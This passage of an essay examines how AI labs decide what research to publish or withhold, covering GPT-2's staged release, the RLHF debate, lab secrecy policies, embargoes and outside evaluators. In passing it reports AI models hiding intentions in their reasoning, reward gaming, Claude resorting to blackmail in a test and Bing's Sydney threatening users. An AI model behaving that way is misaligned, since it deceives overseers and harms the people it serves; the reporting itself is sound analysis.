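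Of the respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most did not regard publishing the weights as an absolute duty, even though it was common practice. However, the question about review described serious discussion of the ethical implications, and someone can favour that without wanting anyone to have the power to block a paper. The response rate was 17%, and researchers who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

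### What remains in 2026

GPT-2 is now trivial to reproduce. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who, in January 2026, trained a model that beat GPT-2 on a combined set of tests. The training took about three hours and cost roughly $73, about one six-hundredth of the original cost, which the developer puts at $43,000. This implies that the cost fell by an average factor of about 2.5 each year, or roughly halved every nine months, the time OpenAI took to release all four versions of GPT-2.

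Structured access has lasted much better than releasing successively larger versions of a model. In April 2026, Anthropic combined structured access with a staged release for Claude Mythos Preview, but the stages depended on who could use the model rather than its size. The organisations that got it first also had a specific task, which was to fix their own software. In 2019, OpenAI had hoped the public would use the delay to become more sceptical of what it read, but it had no way to tell when people were sceptical enough.

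No comparable expectation has become standard for models that anyone can download. Many developers publish the full weights on the day they announce a model, and they have no common rule about what to test first or whom to warn.

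## Training from human feedback: safety research that also improved products

GPT-2 and GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but they often failed to do what a user asked. GPT-3 might answer a question with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web. Researchers who worried about advanced AI helped solve this problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they published the method. Like the hypothetical method for making models easier to correct, RLHF made models both better at following instructions and more useful.

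### How the training works

People often can't define a good answer but can usually tell which of two is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used such comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. A person watched short clips of the behavior in pairs and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to the goal. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do a backflip.

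OpenAI later adapted the method to language models. To build InstructGPT, which it described in early 2022, the company started with GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate those answers. The model then produced several answers to each request, and the contractors ranked them.

OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The scores predict people's choices according to

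P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of being the favourite, and an answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' choices as likely as possible. The reward model can then score far more answers than the contractors could read.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. But the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that people ranked. If training used the score alone, the language model could drift towards odd answers that score well and that nobody would like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, so that training maximised the average of

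r − β · log(π / π₀).

Here π₀ is the probability that the model gave an answer before this step, π is the probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With ideal training, π ends up proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β). Suppose the model initially gives a helpful answer 10% of the time and an unhelpful one 90% of the time, and the helpful answer scores two points higher. With β = 1, the probability of the helpful answer rises to 45%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 86%.

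People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. A rival that already had a language model could therefore make it much more useful with little extra computing, though it would have to pay people to write and rank answers.

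A rival could also use the method without much of its safety benefit. The reward model learns whatever preferences the contractors express, so a developer can tell them to reward helpfulness and ignore harm. The resulting model would follow instructions better, which is part of what alignment researchers wanted, but it would follow dangerous ones too.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had 100 million monthly users by January. Other large developers soon trained their chatbots in similar ways. In 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2, which it had tuned with more than a million human comparisons.

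Some people in AI safety thought the researchers behind RLHF had made a serious mistake. They believed RLHF had turned an erratic text generator into something companies could sell, which attracted investment and set off a race between Microsoft and Google. Others thought companies would have had to fix the erratic output anyway to sell chatbots, so safety researchers should have worked on the dangers that RLHF doesn't address.

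In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work about two months after ChatGPT's launch. He thought that RLHF had so far added little to companies' revenue, because a model trained to imitate good answers was almost as useful. He also thought safety researchers were too few to account for much of the field's progress. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI a few days closer.

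Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that ChatGPT also had a stronger underlying model and a convenient interface, and that the public had not noticed how much language models had already improved.

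They also disagreed about two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but another commenter had tested 002 and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because the newer models may have learned from different data, and OpenAI had also used human ratings to choose the examples for 002.

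The two men's estimates were closer than their language suggested. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought this might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, one or two weeks closer. He thought AGI might have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. These are guesses. Habryka also worried that more companies had joined the race and would make regulation harder.

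Christiano thought alignment research had gained more than enough to make up for this. Researchers could study how real models mislead the people who evaluate them, and RLHF provided components for harder methods, such as having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives examples that support his view. The company says its work on Constitutional AI, in which a model helps judge answers against written principles, would not have been possible without earlier work on RLHF.

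Critics also feared that RLHF would hide dangerous behaviour by teaching models to look good. Christiano answered that researchers could still examine models trained without RLHF, or deliberately use weak evaluators to see how a model learns to fool them. This answer is good for a lab that runs such experiments, but less reassuring for a company that stops checking for dangerous behaviour once its chatbot behaves well.

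### Would others have found it?

Christiano was confident that other developers would have used RLHF once it became valuable. Habryka doubted this, because the only other lab he knew of with a working RLHF system was Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. DeepMind isn't independent evidence either, because its researchers had helped write the 2017 paper.

The lack of independent versions after 2017 is weak evidence that nobody else would have developed the method, since researchers have little reason to rediscover something they can read about. Earlier work is better evidence. The formula that turns comparisons into scores dates from 1952, and researchers had trained agents on people's rankings by 2011. Someone would probably have combined these ideas with language models soon after the models became good enough to sell, though nobody can say how soon.

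One commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed the method anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that developing a method earlier also matters. If others would have taken two years to find it, publishing it gives both alignment researchers and product teams two extra years to use it. Publication is then worthwhile if the alignment researchers make better use of that time.

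The early years support Christiano's view in one respect. From 2017 to about 2020, language models were too weak to make good products, so the method could not have sped up sales by much. But publishing it also helped alignment research less than he had hoped. He conceded that most of the research he had wanted to build on RLHF did not work well at the time. He had expected methods such as debate to work with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need.

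Both effects grew after 2020, but much of the argument concerns ChatGPT rather than the papers. If OpenAI had kept RLHF secret and launched ChatGPT anyway, competitors would still have seen how much people liked it. Google had already trained a chatbot, LaMDA, on conversations that people had rated, without using RLHF. Withholding ChatGPT would probably have slowed the race more than withholding the papers.

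Habryka later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were much worse. Sydney argued with users and threatened some of them in early 2023. But the claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess, and another commenter thought the company had simply trained it badly.

### Three policies for withholding research

Well before ChatGPT, some alignment groups had begun to publish less. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), which came mainly from its executive director, Nate Soares, explains that results would stay internal unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

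Soares contrasted two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating upper and lower bounds for each result. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery of this kind should spread widely. Probability theory cannot sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to developing programs that can. MIRI couldn't tell which kind its own ideas would be, and thought it could take many years to find out.

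MIRI also intended secrecy to help its researchers think. Soares reported that he and others had been avoiding promising ideas because they hadn't worked out whether the ideas might help someone build more powerful AI. Researchers said they could think more freely at closed retreats where they had agreed not to share anything. MIRI expected secrecy to weaken recruitment, reduce outside feedback and make fundraising harder.

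Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the secret research he was most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and did not mention secrecy as a cause. Outsiders can't easily check his explanation without seeing the work, and another group may repeat the same failure. In 2023 MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication.

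Connor Leahy, who had withheld his copy of GPT-2 and then published models at EleutherAI, changed direction again as head of the alignment company Conjecture. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* aims to stop leaks of information that could speed up the development of AGI. It divides projects into three levels:

- Secret: only people on a written list may know about the project.
- Private: members of specified groups may know.
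- Public: anyone may know.

Conjecture's policy is that any technical idea that might conceivably improve AI capabilities should start as secret. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company agree. Even a published technique can be sensitive, since outsiders might pay more attention to it if they knew Conjecture was using it to train models faster.

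The company explains its short lists with a calculation. If 30 employees each have a 95% chance of keeping every secret, and they leak independently, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. With five employees, it is 77%. Secrets shared across an industry are much harder to keep, because even if every employee were 99% reliable, five companies with 30 informed employees each would have only a 22% chance of keeping everything secret.

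In 2023, Anthropic said that it generally did not publish work that makes AI better at tasks of every kind, because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It also delayed the release of its first Claude model, trained in spring 2022, until the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. But it classed RLHF as "alignment capabilities" and considered it safety research, even though the method was commercially valuable.

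A new method like RLHF would therefore start out secret at Conjecture and stay inside MIRI by default, while Anthropic could publish it without breaking its stated policy. Anthropic's approach allows it to publish more safety work, but how much it publishes depends heavily on how it classifies each project. When a method improves both safety and general performance, Anthropic's managers have a lot of freedom to choose the label that suits them.

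### Silence and the size of the safety field

Soares later extended the argument to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He supports this research and suspects it is not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But he thinks researchers will probably reach such insights before they understand models well enough to make them safe, so he wants them to start working privately before they reach those insights. He would like researchers at different organisations to share their findings in a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

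The main counterargument is that secrecy harms safety research more than capabilities research, because the safety field is much smaller. Suppose ten equally productive groups do safety research, and their work supplies 2% of the ideas that capabilities researchers use. If all ten stop publishing, each group can see only its own tenth of the safety field's new ideas, while capabilities researchers still have 98% of theirs. These numbers are invented, but capabilities researchers would lose little as long as most of their ideas come from elsewhere.

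This argument works better for a whole body of research than for a single discovery. A field that supplies 2% of the ideas may still supply one that matters more than the other 98%, and RLHF's critics believe RLHF was such an idea. A group could publish most of its work and hold back the rare result that seems unusually useful for capabilities, but Soares thinks such results are very hard to recognise in advance.

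A private network would avoid some of the loss, because safety groups could still learn from one another. But students and independent researchers would find it harder to enter the field, and every new member would make a leak more likely. Soares acknowledges that keeping research private has drawbacks and leaves researchers to weigh them. He would rather direct capabilities research became private first, since it poses the more immediate danger.

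### Safety hoarding

A lab might also withhold safety research because sharing it would help competitors. The term "safety hoarding", which dates from 2025, means delaying the publication of important safety work for commercial reasons. A lab might want to advertise its models as more reliable, or avoid bad publicity about a problem it has found. If it expects stricter regulation, it may also want to be the only company that already knows how to comply.

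Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025, for example, that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. For AI, the incentive to withhold safety knowledge is probably strongest where a method also prevents everyday failures. A business customer will pay for a model that doesn't delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a small reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe, because everyone else shares the benefit.

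Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has kept safety work to itself. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. A former policy researcher there said that papers describing a problem without offering a solution were much harder to get approved.

Neither account shows that the motive was commercial. Writing a paper takes weeks that researchers could spend on their next experiment, and many internal results are too minor to justify that time. A lab may also hold back a safety method because it would improve capabilities. For example, techniques for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge might also make the AI more capable.

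Labs have also published findings that made their products look worse. In 2025 OpenAI warned that if developers penalise a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may learn to hide them. Researchers from several companies later jointly warned that developers could lose the ability to monitor AI reasoning. Anthropic reported that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test, and many news articles then blamed Claude in particular. Coverage like that gives other companies a reason to withhold similar results.

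But these are mostly warnings, which embarrass a company somewhat and give competitors little they can sell. The worry is that labs hoard methods that work. Anthropic did publish one, Constitutional AI, but that was in 2022. There is too little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 to show how many such methods the labs have kept private.

If labs do keep safety methods to themselves, several teams may spend time and computing power solving the same problem, while others train stronger models without the solution. Outside researchers can limit the damage by redoing the work and publishing it. This duplication has some value because it also tests whether the method works on other models.

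### What companies share through the Frontier Model Forum

Companies can also share safety information with each other without publishing it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to exchange some kinds of safety information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

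The companies share information about weaknesses in AI models, people who try to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The weaknesses include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) adds that companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The arrangement also includes protections for intellectual property and against breaches of competition law.

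A better training method does not fit clearly into any of these three categories. A company that learns of a new jailbreak can share it through the Frontier Model Forum, and other members may use it to train their models to resist the attack. But the company has no evident obligation to share a method that would make every model easier to correct. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* mentions "enhanced safety protocols" among the material that members had exchanged, but doesn't describe them.

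A rule that limits companies to safety uses would also be hard to apply to a method like RLHF. If a company used RLHF to make a model more obedient, it would also make the model more useful to customers, and nobody could separate the two effects afterwards. The rule would be easier to apply to a list of jailbreaks, which a company can use to improve its defences without making its chatbot much better at other tasks.

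The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at its member companies, but gives few details. The agreement's full text isn't public, so outsiders can't check what happens if a company breaks it. Unlike security researchers who find software flaws, the companies haven't set a date for making the information public. This may be sensible for jailbreaks, because a new one can endanger users of many models and may have no complete fix.

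Less careful developers outside the Frontier Model Forum also don't receive the safety knowledge its members share. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, and each new participant would make that knowledge more widely available but harder to keep secret. The Forum warns that companies will share less if they think sharing could expose them to penalties, legal claims or a competitive disadvantage.

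Members cooperate more easily when they have a common commercial interest. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that trained models on American models' answers. Information about this copying helps each company protect its lead, while a company that shares a better safety method may lose some of its lead.

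The same three companies are also planning a standards body modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could require its members to share safety methods as well as warnings, but only if the companies gave it that power.

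## From the Transformer paper to six-month embargoes: publishing among commercial rivals

AI companies once published methods that were worth far more commercially than most safety research. The best-known example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Google researchers described it in full in June 2017, and rivals built products on it. By 2025, Google's AI lab was holding some papers back for six months, and other leading labs were publishing results while disclosing little about how they got them.

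Earlier translation programs mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. Each step needed the result of the step before, so a computer could not work on all the words at once. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed this restriction. For every word, a Transformer calculates three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get scores for how relevant the words are to each other. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values:

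Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V.

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for the whole text, d is the length of each query, and softmax turns scores into weights. If two words score 1 and 0 after division by √d, they get weights of 73% and 27%. During training, the model can process all the words at once, so the design suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

"Attention Is All You Need" listed the number of layers, the size of each, the training data and the settings of the training algorithm. The larger of its two models took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight chips, so a strong team could rebuild it from the paper.

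In 2017 the Transformer looked like a better and cheaper translation program that also did well at analysing grammar. A reviewer would have struggled to predict that it would lead to ChatGPT more than five years later. Delaying the paper by six months would probably have made little difference to ChatGPT's development. Keeping it secret for years might have, but other researchers were working on the same problem. Most of the best translation programs already used attention alongside word-by-word processing, and at least three earlier designs had tried to process words in parallel. Someone would probably have found a similar design, though it is hard to say when.

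### The embargo at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its sources were seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They described stricter vetting, more bureaucracy and a six-month embargo on strategically sensitive papers about generative AI.

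Managers also blocked some papers completely. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model, and comparisons that made Gemini look bad. The lab also stopped some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming "hostile". One scientist called being unable to publish "a career killer". In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez writes that another scientist could not imagine the company releasing the Transformer paper now.

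DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that it was updating its policies so that its teams could continue to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

Blocking an unfavourable comparison protects only a company's reputation, unlike an embargo on new techniques, which protects its lead over rivals. Papers on flaws in rivals' systems are a separate case, because users may be at risk until someone fixes the flaws. DeepMind could use coordinated disclosure for these papers instead of blocking them.

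Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best downloadable models match the best closed ones after about four months. If followers' waits averaged four months and fitted Commey's formula, about 78% of followers would have a substitute by the end of a six-month embargo. They might have used a different method, so the paper could still teach them something. But it would have lost much of its competitive value, so DeepMind would give up fairly little by publishing it.

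Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as readily. The reported embargo was aimed at generative AI, so it might not have covered such work. However, ITdaily also reports that teams working on Gemini products got more resources than research teams, which could leave DeepMind with less research to publish.

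### What companies gain from publishing

Publishing used to help DeepMind recruit. In 2022, DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, according to figures from the search company Zeta Alpha cited by Sifted.

DeepMind has since become less attractive to researchers. In early 2023 it hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two for each one who left. Nolan's figures come from Zeki Data, a company that tracks the careers of technical staff. Zeki suggests that the publication rules may have contributed, but current and former employees also mentioned higher pay elsewhere, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

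Where people went after they left is also hard to explain by a simple preference for openness. A quarter went to Anthropic, which said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish work on making AI more capable. Another 14% went to OpenAI, which was hardly more open about its models. A lab probably loses fewer recruits over a strict policy when its main competitors are just as strict. The first labs to restrict publication may have made it easier for the rest to follow.

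Publishing can also help a company improve its own work, because outsiders test it, find mistakes and build on it. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said commercial pressure had reduced this kind of sharing. He called the change "a shame" but understandable, and thought slower progress might be good. Staff at leading labs told Albergotti that people changed jobs so often that secrecy made little difference and the labs might as well publish.

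Both could be partly right. Labs that can afford to hire one another's researchers will learn many of one another's ideas, while universities and small companies will not. Secrecy would then slow the field as a whole but give the leading labs little advantage over one another.

### Why two companies may both withhold

Suppose companies A and B each discover a useful method. Each starts with a payoff of 5. A company that publishes gains 1 from easier recruitment, a better reputation and improvements made by outsiders, but loses 3 because it gives up its lead. The other company gains 4 from learning the method. These numbers are invented and leave out any effect on the public.

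| | B publishes | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A gets 3, B gets 9 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 9, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B publishes, A gets 9 by withholding and 7 by publishing. If B withholds, A gets 5 by withholding and 3 by publishing. Withholding is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both withhold and get 5, though both would have got 7 by publishing.

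The result depends on how much a lead is worth. If companies lost only 0.5 by giving up the lead, they would gain more than they lost by publishing, and both would publish without any agreement. Google may have seen the Transformer roughly this way in 2017, when it was competing for researchers and nobody was selling chatbots to millions of people. ChatGPT made a lead in language models much more valuable. Companies could have started withholding research for that reason, even if nobody's belief in open science had changed.

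### Repeated dealings and staff who change jobs

Companies that deal with each other repeatedly can respond to what happened last time. Suppose A and B each publish until the other withholds, then withhold forever. A company that breaks the arrangement gets 9 instead of 7 once, and 5 instead of 7 in every later round. Let δ be the chance that there is another round. Continuing to publish is worth 7/(1 − δ) on average, while withholding from now on is worth

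9 + 5δ/(1 − δ).

Publishing is better if δ is above 1/2. So the arrangement can last if both companies expect to keep exchanging results for a while, but it may fail if one of them thinks the next discovery will decide who wins.

It is also hard to notice that a rival has withheld something. If A can break the arrangement for two rounds before B finds out, δ has to be above about 0.71. An embargo makes withholding even harder to notice, because B can't tell whether A's missing paper is delayed or doesn't exist.

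Rivals may find it easier to exchange things that reveal less. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a deal to test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Through such a test, a company can learn about its model's weaknesses without handing over its training method. In the table's terms, a company loses much less than 3 by sharing, so the exchange requires less trust.

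The calculation also changes when staff move between companies. Suppose B has a probability *m* of learning A's method by hiring someone who knows it. Withholding then protects A's lead only with probability 1 − *m*, so if A publishes, it loses an extra 3(1 − *m*) on average and still gains 1. A does better to publish once *m* is above two-thirds.

Departing employees clearly do take some knowledge with them. Noam Shazeer, who proposed the attention formula above, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. Of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. But people can't memorize whole datasets or codebases, and they may have promised to keep secrets. A company worried about departures can also restrict what each employee knows instead of publishing more, which is roughly Conjecture's policy.

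### The GPT-4 report and the Transparency Index

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style model" trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with RLHF. It gave no further details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, all of which Google's researchers had described for the Transformer six years earlier. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" but did not say which reason applied to which details.

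The report still told competitors something valuable. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with as little as one ten-thousandth of the computing. It used a formula of the form

L(C) = a · Cᵇ + c,

where C is the amount of computing and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the smaller models. A rival could learn that large training runs were predictable, which makes it less risky to pay for one. But OpenAI left out the fitted numbers and plotted computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could not tell how much it had used.

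OpenAI disclosed much more about what GPT-4 could do and where it failed, including exam scores, a discussion of risks and some of its safety measures. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with setting an example by presenting benchmarks, safety information and limitations together. Reports of this kind help people decide whether to use a model, but they are much less useful for reproducing it or checking the developer's tests.

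*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Google six. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and the use and effects of their models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and design.

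The fall in the average probably overstates the change. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the researchers changed the questions, made some harder and added four companies, two of which tied for the lowest score. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. In 2024 many companies had gained points by giving the researchers information they had never published. However, some companies did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

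Commercial incentives sometimes favour openness. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, and companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the rest. Business customers may want to know where the training data came from before they sign a contract, so disclosure can help sell the product. The five Frontier Model Forum members that Wan and colleagues scored all came in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one.

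Even developers who publish their weights usually keep something back. Mozilla examined 16 prominent open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

### Mathematical results without the method

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof, produced using an unreleased version of Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

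Mathematics suits this kind of publication because readers can check a proof without knowing how the model that wrote it was trained. The Xena Project notes in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error. Mathematicians can use the theorems in their own work, while rivals learn only that a model can prove them. Knowing this may be enough to make rivals try harder, as with the missing uranium papers.

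Most other results are harder to check. If a lab announces that a new training method makes its model more honest, outsiders need access to the model and a good test to check the claim. They also need the method to find out whether it works on other models. A norm of publishing results but not methods would therefore work fairly well for mathematics but badly for safety research.

Withholding a method doesn't stop others from finding it, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in early 2025 with a method for training models to reason. But everyone else has to repeat the search, as they do when companies withhold safety research.

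### The dispute over outside evaluators

Independent evaluators become more important if outsiders can't see a lab's methods. Some now work inside the companies, where they can see more of the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

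Proposed safeguards against leaks to competitors included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two labs at once. The second safeguard would also make it harder for one team to compare how careful different labs are.

Anthropic objected that the account did not fit all its arrangements. It said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say so if the cuts were large. In *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, Stan (2026) adds that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

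A new evaluator may well misunderstand what it sees, so letting the lab correct factual mistakes is reasonable. A right to approve the report gives the lab much more control, and over the evaluators with the least reputation to lose and the most reason to please their first client.

Some of the conflict will remain even if everyone acts in good faith. Another person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that trade secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risks. Suppose an evaluator finds that a certain kind of reward makes a model hide its reasoning. The public should know about the problem, but describing it properly might reveal how the lab trains its models.

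### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A company can withhold something for both reasons at once. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates about the companies' internal models. According to Mills, many employees no longer believed that the most powerful models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first.

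These fears are evidence that at least some people favor withholding for safety reasons, since many of them would presumably benefit if their employer sold a better product. But a model kept inside a company still poses some of the danger, and only that company can use it. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

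A company may also have an ordinary reason not to release a model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased model, "Model 2", heavily for coding and other internal work. It had no plans to release the model and described it as one of many exploratory versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider who knew only that Anthropic was withholding the model could easily have assumed it was dangerous, which the company had not claimed.

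A safety reason is easier to judge if the company wrote down the rule before having to apply it. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities. The delay postponed the sale of a new product, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than an embargo that protects a product already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. Outsiders should compare the old and new versions to see whether OpenAI moved the threshold just as a model reached it.

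What a lab withholds also helps show whether its motive is safety or competition. A lab that fears misuse has reason to hide the steps that would help an attacker, and to publish its evidence of the danger and any defence against it. It has no safety reason to hide a test in which its chatbot came second. The length of a safety delay should also depend on events, such as a fix becoming available or another group publishing the same method. A six-month delay for every strategic paper seems to be based more on how long a competitive lead is worth protecting.

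A lab's reasons for withholding research are hardest to judge when a method would make all models more capable. The lab can sincerely worry that incautious developers will use the method and also want to keep it from competitors, and it would act much the same for either reason. One useful check is whether the lab lets people who don't compete with it read the withheld material and report publicly on its reasons. An evaluator could say how much of a report the lab cut to prevent misuse, and how much to protect trade secrets, without revealing the missing text.

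## DeepSeek-R1: how fast a withheld method spread

In September 2024 OpenAI announced its o1 model and kept the training method private. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that did about as well at mathematics, and a paper explaining how to train it. Companies that withhold methods for commercial reasons hope to gain time, and in this case OpenAI gained about four months.

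o1 is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its score on a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad would place it among the top 500 students in the country. OpenAI disclosed that o1 had learned to use its chain of thought through "large-scale" reinforcement learning, but not which problems, rewards or algorithm it had used. It also hid the reasoning from users, as Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Rivals could therefore collect o1's answers but not the steps that led to them.

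### How DeepSeek trained R1

RLHF uses a reward model that imitates people's preferences. DeepSeek mostly used problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for these problems because, during long training, models find ways to get high scores from it without doing the task.

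They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had learned only to continue text. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a simple program gave each answer a reward r for being correct and for following the required format. The training algorithm then compared each reward with those of the other answers:

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

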